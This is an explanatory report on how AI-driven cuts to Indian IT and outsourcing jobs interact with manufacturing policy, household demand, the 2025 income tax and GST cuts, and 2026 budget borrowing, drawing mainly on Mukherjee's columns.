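AI seems to be affecting hiring, and Pokharna's account suggests that graduates will bear much of the damage, so the form of support matters. Unemployment insurance usually pays people who have worked and contributed, so it would help a programmer whom TCS dismisses at 45 but not a graduate who never gets a first offer. A cash transfer that did not depend on past employment could reach both.

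India has debated such a transfer before. In 2019 the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi campaigned on a guaranteed minimum income, but the proposal failed to excite voters. Khar (2026), in *From NYAY to AI*, reports that AI has revived discussion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Thorbecke is wary of the idea because it relies on politicians to redistribute wealth without reducing citizens to consumers. Mukherjee's columns on AI and Indian jobs do not discuss universal basic income.

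### Office workers elsewhere in Asia

Mukherjee's proposals for office workers are about India. His author page at The Business Times, which carries only some of his work, lists no column on office workers in the Philippines or Singapore. Its columns on Singapore cover rents, electricity prices and property trusts.

Singapore's government offers workers career guidance, skills training, job matching and help with redesigning jobs, according to gov.sg's *How Singaporean Workers Are Supported Through the AI Transition* (2026). In May 2026, Parliament debated a motion calling for an AI transition with "no jobless growth".

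The Philippines has more call-centre workers than India, so one might expect AI to displace workers there early. Fortune reports that the economist Torsten Slok looked for signs of this and found none. Unemployment fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026 in the Philippines, and from around 7% to 6% in India. But the national rate is a poor test for India, because outsourcing employs about 1% of the workforce. Even if a tenth of outsourcing staff lost their jobs and found no other work, unemployment would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points.

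## Manufacturing, domestic demand and taxes

If outsourcing firms hire fewer graduates, India will need other employers to hire them and other consumers to make up for their lost spending. Mukherjee has often written about factories, household budgets and taxes, but seldom with AI in mind. His proposals in these areas are for the economy in general, and the link to coders' jobs comes mostly from other writers.

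Three of his columns show how weak that link is. *India spooks investors instead of calming them* (2026), his column on the February 2026 budget as reprinted by ThePrint, mentions AI only in passing remarks about data centres and low-quality online videos. *What Can India Do to Stop the Capital Flight?* (Mukherjee, 2026) starts from the Iran war, a wider trade deficit and a falling rupee. The Business Times presents *Fear comes to India's property developers* as a column about builders who may be running out of money as demand slows and must become more efficient to recover.

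### Factories as the alternative employer

Mukherjee thinks coding jobs matter so much partly because Indian industry never created enough work. He does not suggest in his main columns on AI that coders should move into factories.

The Modi government is pursuing the factory remedy mainly through the Production Linked Incentive scheme, which pays manufacturers according to how much they make in India. The payments lower the cost of producing there and are meant to encourage companies to build plants, hire workers and win orders that would otherwise go to China. According to the Press Information Bureau's *PLI Scheme* (2025), the government set aside 1.97 trillion rupees for the scheme, had approved 806 applications by August 2025 and wants manufacturing to reach 25% of GDP.

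Mukherjee doubts that companies will build the plants. In *Modi's growth mythology needs a reboot*, Mukherjee (2025) urged India to stop trying to copy China's long investment boom. Companies did not know how hard Chinese rivals would push into India after losing American sales, how much a weaker yuan would help those rivals, or whether Indian households could afford what new factories made. He noted that companies had announced 22% fewer new projects in the latest quarter than a year earlier, and quoted economists at the bank Nomura who worried that the slowdown might hold back private investment. He expected Apple and other multinationals to keep moving some production to India, but thought that merely assembling products would add little value.

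Later figures mostly support his view. Rhodium Group's *Can India Finally Realize Its Manufacturing Ambitions?* (2026) puts manufacturing at 12.4% of GDP, lower than a decade earlier and about half the target. India also took over far less of China's share of American imports than Vietnam and Mexico did. In an interview with Jacob (2026), *AI won't kill jobs, only professions*, Ruchir Sharma of Rockefeller International mainly blamed India's business climate. None of this proves that the subsidies failed, because manufacturing might have shrunk further without them.

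The government kept trying in the 2026 budget, with plans for Indian chip technology and for "corridors" to produce rare earths, the minerals used in permanent magnets. Mukherjee thought the chips were a long way off. He dismissed the rare-earth plan because the government had not worked out how to handle the environmental conflict over mining the coast.

There is some sign that factories might have room for graduates who can't find office work. Geosquare's *India's Real Estate Sector Grapples with AI-Driven Challenges in the Tech Industry* (2026), an unsigned article on a property website, cites a survey of employers in 20 cities. In manufacturing, engineering and infrastructure, 70% of firms planned to expand their payrolls between April and September 2026, compared with 38% of IT firms and 32% of call centres and similar businesses. But the survey didn't measure how many people the firms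 wanted to hire, and it predated the Iran war.

The jobs may not suit displaced white-collar workers either. Geosquare expects mechanics, technicians and nurses to benefit, but a graduate who used to process payrolls isn't trained for any of these jobs. Mukherjee gives no factory wage in his columns on growth and the budget. His point about assembly suggests that the wage would be low, because an employer can't keep paying workers more than the value they add. By his figures, the five largest outsourcing firms add about $40,000 per employee a year, and few assembly lines will come near that.

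Automation weakens the case further. Aiyar (2026), in *AI reads the pink slip. Politicians don't*, points to a Xiaomi plant that makes smartphones with no workers on site. Economists at Canara Bank, in *AI disruption on credit portfolio of FI*, warn that such "lights-out" factories could leave older, labour-heavy manufacturers unable to compete or repay their loans. India could therefore raise manufacturing's share of GDP without adding many jobs. Automated plants need engineers to run and repair the machines, and that work would suit some former coders better than assembly. But these plants need far fewer engineers than older plants need assembly workers.

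### Families before firms

Mukherjee's general remedy is to support household spending. He began arguing for this in January 2024, in a column that The Star reprinted as *India's growth with Chinese features* (2024). Spending by Indian households had usually made up 55% to 60% of GDP, while Chinese households had struggled to pass 40%. He argued that India may have grown more slowly because it invested less, but that it also avoided China's financial excesses and dependence on debt. He worried that India was now becoming more like China.

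A year later he wrote that the finance minister's priority "must be families not firms". Growth was on track to slow to 6.4% from 8.2% the year before, and car dealers held nearly two months of unsold stock. In a survey of 16,000 consumers, one in four expected their household's earnings to fall by at least a quarter in 2025.

When families have more money after tax, they buy more, and shops and dealers clear their unsold goods and place new orders. Manufacturers have a reason to add capacity and staff only after that happens. Mukherjee thinks the government had this backwards when it cut the corporate tax rate in 2019. The cut, which he called the "wrong medicine", raised companies' profits without bringing them more customers.

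He wanted policymakers to rely mainly on the budget because deep interest rate cuts could send the rupee into an uncontrolled slide and make imported energy more expensive. However, he was vague about what the budget should contain. He thought the government should spend more on infrastructure and, in the longer run, fix the goods and services tax (GST), a national tax on consumption, and use part of the revenue to improve cities. He reported loud calls for income tax cuts but said it remained to be seen whether they would steady demand. He scorned the cash that state politicians promise women before elections, because they remove some recipients from the list after winning.

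That last complaint is about how politicians run the schemes, and it would not rule out a permanent, predictable cash transfer. Mukherjee does not propose one or mention AI in the column.

### From a lost salary to an unsold flat

AI could undermine his remedy by shrinking the incomes of the people who spend most freely. IT workers are a tiny share of the workforce, but they live mostly in a few cities and many buy homes. Their incomes have driven housing demand in Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Pune, according to NDTV's *Today's Your Last Working Day*. The same report said the American software company Oracle had laid off about 12,000 people in India.

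In Geosquare's account, programmers who lose their jobs, or fear they will, put off buying a flat. Investors who bought unfinished flats to let to engineers find few tenants, and the number of unsold homes grows. Banks then start to worry about borrowers they used to consider safe. Canara Bank's economists expect more missed payments on mortgages and personal loans, and falling property prices around technology hubs. Workers in shops and services near the offices would lose income too.

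Economists at state-owned Canara have suggested that banks lend less to borrowers whose jobs AI might take. A bank would finance 60% of the price of a home instead of the usual 80%. On a flat costing 10 million rupees, the buyer's deposit would double from 2 million to 4 million. This would protect the bank if prices fell, but it would also shut out some buyers, which could help push prices down. Another suggestion is that companies replacing staff with AI should put part of the saved wages into a reserve for repaying their debts. This would give lenders, but not the workers, a claim on the savings.

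It is unclear how much of this AI has caused. Geosquare counted a net loss of 85,000 jobs at the five largest outsourcing firms over three years, but also blamed American tariffs and the Iran war. A long hiring slowdown can hurt the housing market even without layoffs, because graduates who aren't hired don't take out mortgages.

Mukherjee offers no plan for home buyers or IT-dependent cities in either his case for families or his budget column. The general consumer support he recommends would help only if it reached households that had lost a salary, which depends on which taxes the government cuts.

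### Who gained from the tax cuts

Within nine months, the government did much of what he had discussed. Its February 2025 budget exempted people earning up to 1.2 million rupees (about $14,000) a year from income tax. Modi called it the most middle-class-friendly budget in India's history (Palit 2025, *India's Middle-Class Budget*).

Most Indians gained nothing directly, because they earned too little to pay the tax. Swaminomics' *Decoding the Budget* puts the new threshold at about five times the average income per head. Only about 40 million households pay income tax, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Even with five people in each, that is 200 million of India's 1.4 billion people. The change helps coders who keep their jobs, but not those who lose them and have no salary to tax.

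The tax cut also stimulated the economy less than it seemed to. The government kept investment spending almost flat, at 11.2 trillion rupees, although Mukherjee had asked for more infrastructure. It was also reducing its deficit, which by Swaminomics' calculation withdrew more demand from the economy than the tax cut added.

The GST cuts in September 2025 reached more people, since everyone who shops pays the tax. The International Food Policy Research Institute's *Balancing external shocks and domestic reforms* lists the main changes. The rate on vehicles and machinery fell from 28% to 18%, and the government removed the tax from some staple foods, dairy products and medicines. It raised the rate on tobacco and some drinks from 28% to 40%. Mukherjee had complained in January that GST had "gone utterly wild", with different rates for salted and sweet popcorn, and the changes at least partly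 addressed his complaint. Cheaper food helps an unemployed graduate, but the saving is tiny compared with a lost salary.

The government also presented the GST cuts as a defence against the 50% tariffs the United States imposed in August. Its chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, argued that lower prices would lead Indians to buy more and partly make up for lost exports, according to AB magazine's *India overhauls taxation system*. But the extra spending would not necessarily support the workers who lost export business. Higher car sales, for example, don't help a leather worker whose American orders have stopped or a programmer whose client is a bank in New York.

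By February 2026, Mukherjee had concluded that neither tax cut had "moved the needle" on nominal GDP (GDP before adjusting for inflation). He called the cuts a gamble that had left the government with "a serious revenue hole". He judged the GST cut early, when it was barely four months old. Nominal GDP is also an awkward test of that cut, because a lower sales tax reduces prices and can hold the figure down even when families buy more. But it is the right measure for his worry about revenue, since tax receipts depend on it.

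Mukherjee opposed the general company tax cut of 2019, but in November 2025 he asked for generous tax breaks for corporate research in response to AI. The two views are consistent if the breaks go only to companies that do the research. A general cut gives outsourcing firms more cash for shareholder payouts, which he wants them to stop making.

### How much India can afford

Mukherjee criticized the 2026 budget most harshly for its borrowing. The government planned to sell a record 17.2 trillion rupees ($187 billion) of bonds, 18% more than the year before. He feared "fiscal dominance", in which a central bank puts financing the government ahead of controlling inflation. If investors won't buy all the bonds at current interest rates, the Reserve Bank of India has to buy many of them or let borrowing costs rise for the central government and the states. Buying them helps keep rates low, which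 can weaken the rupee and drive away foreign investors, who had already withdrawn a net $14 billion from Indian shares over the previous year.

The government was also counting on 3.2 trillion rupees in dividends from the Reserve Bank and other state-owned financial institutions. Mukherjee, drawing on Viral Acharya, a former deputy governor of the bank, warned that state-owned companies might also have to pay higher dividends to help fund a 9% rise in infrastructure spending. These companies might then delay their own investment and hiring, so some of the jobs gained from building roads would come at the expense of jobs elsewhere.

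Mukherjee found little in the budget about employment, which he considers India's biggest challenge along with labour productivity. An internship programme had "bombed", and the government now offered "content creator labs" in schools and colleges. Its tax holiday for foreign cloud companies would bring data centres that use a lot of power and water but create few jobs.

The government's defenders considered the same budget prudent. Rai (2026), in *Indian Budget 2026-27*, praised its fiscal discipline and investment in infrastructure, and pointed out that existing commitments leave a finance minister very little flexibility. Semafor's *India unveils budget, but investors aren't impressed* (2026) noted that the government was aiming for a smaller deficit. A smaller deficit is compatible with record bond sales because governments also borrow to repay old debt. Another columnist in ThePrint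 observed that companies, investors and friendly economists had urged the government to loosen its policy, but it had mostly done the opposite.

Mukherjee wanted the budget to support families, but a year later he objected to the borrowing that followed. He does not say in either column which taxes should rise or which spending should fall to pay for the support.

India's position had worsened by June 2026, when Mukherjee described foreign investment drying up and official reserves shrinking in a column on capital flight. This fits his warning in February, although the Iran war was a new shock. Some people were proposing that state-run banks borrow overseas for the government, as they did in 2013, when they raised $34 billion. The caption in The Business Times attributes the rupee's weakness mainly to low Indian interest rates. Raising rates would help the currency but also make mortgages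 and government debt more expensive.

The state of the budget matters much more for some kinds of support than for others. Paying every Indian 1,000 rupees a month would cost 16.8 trillion rupees a year, almost as much as the record bond sale. If a tenth of the 6 million outsourcing workers lost their jobs, paying each of them 20,000 rupees a month for six months would cost 72 billion rupees, or about 0.4% of the bond sale.
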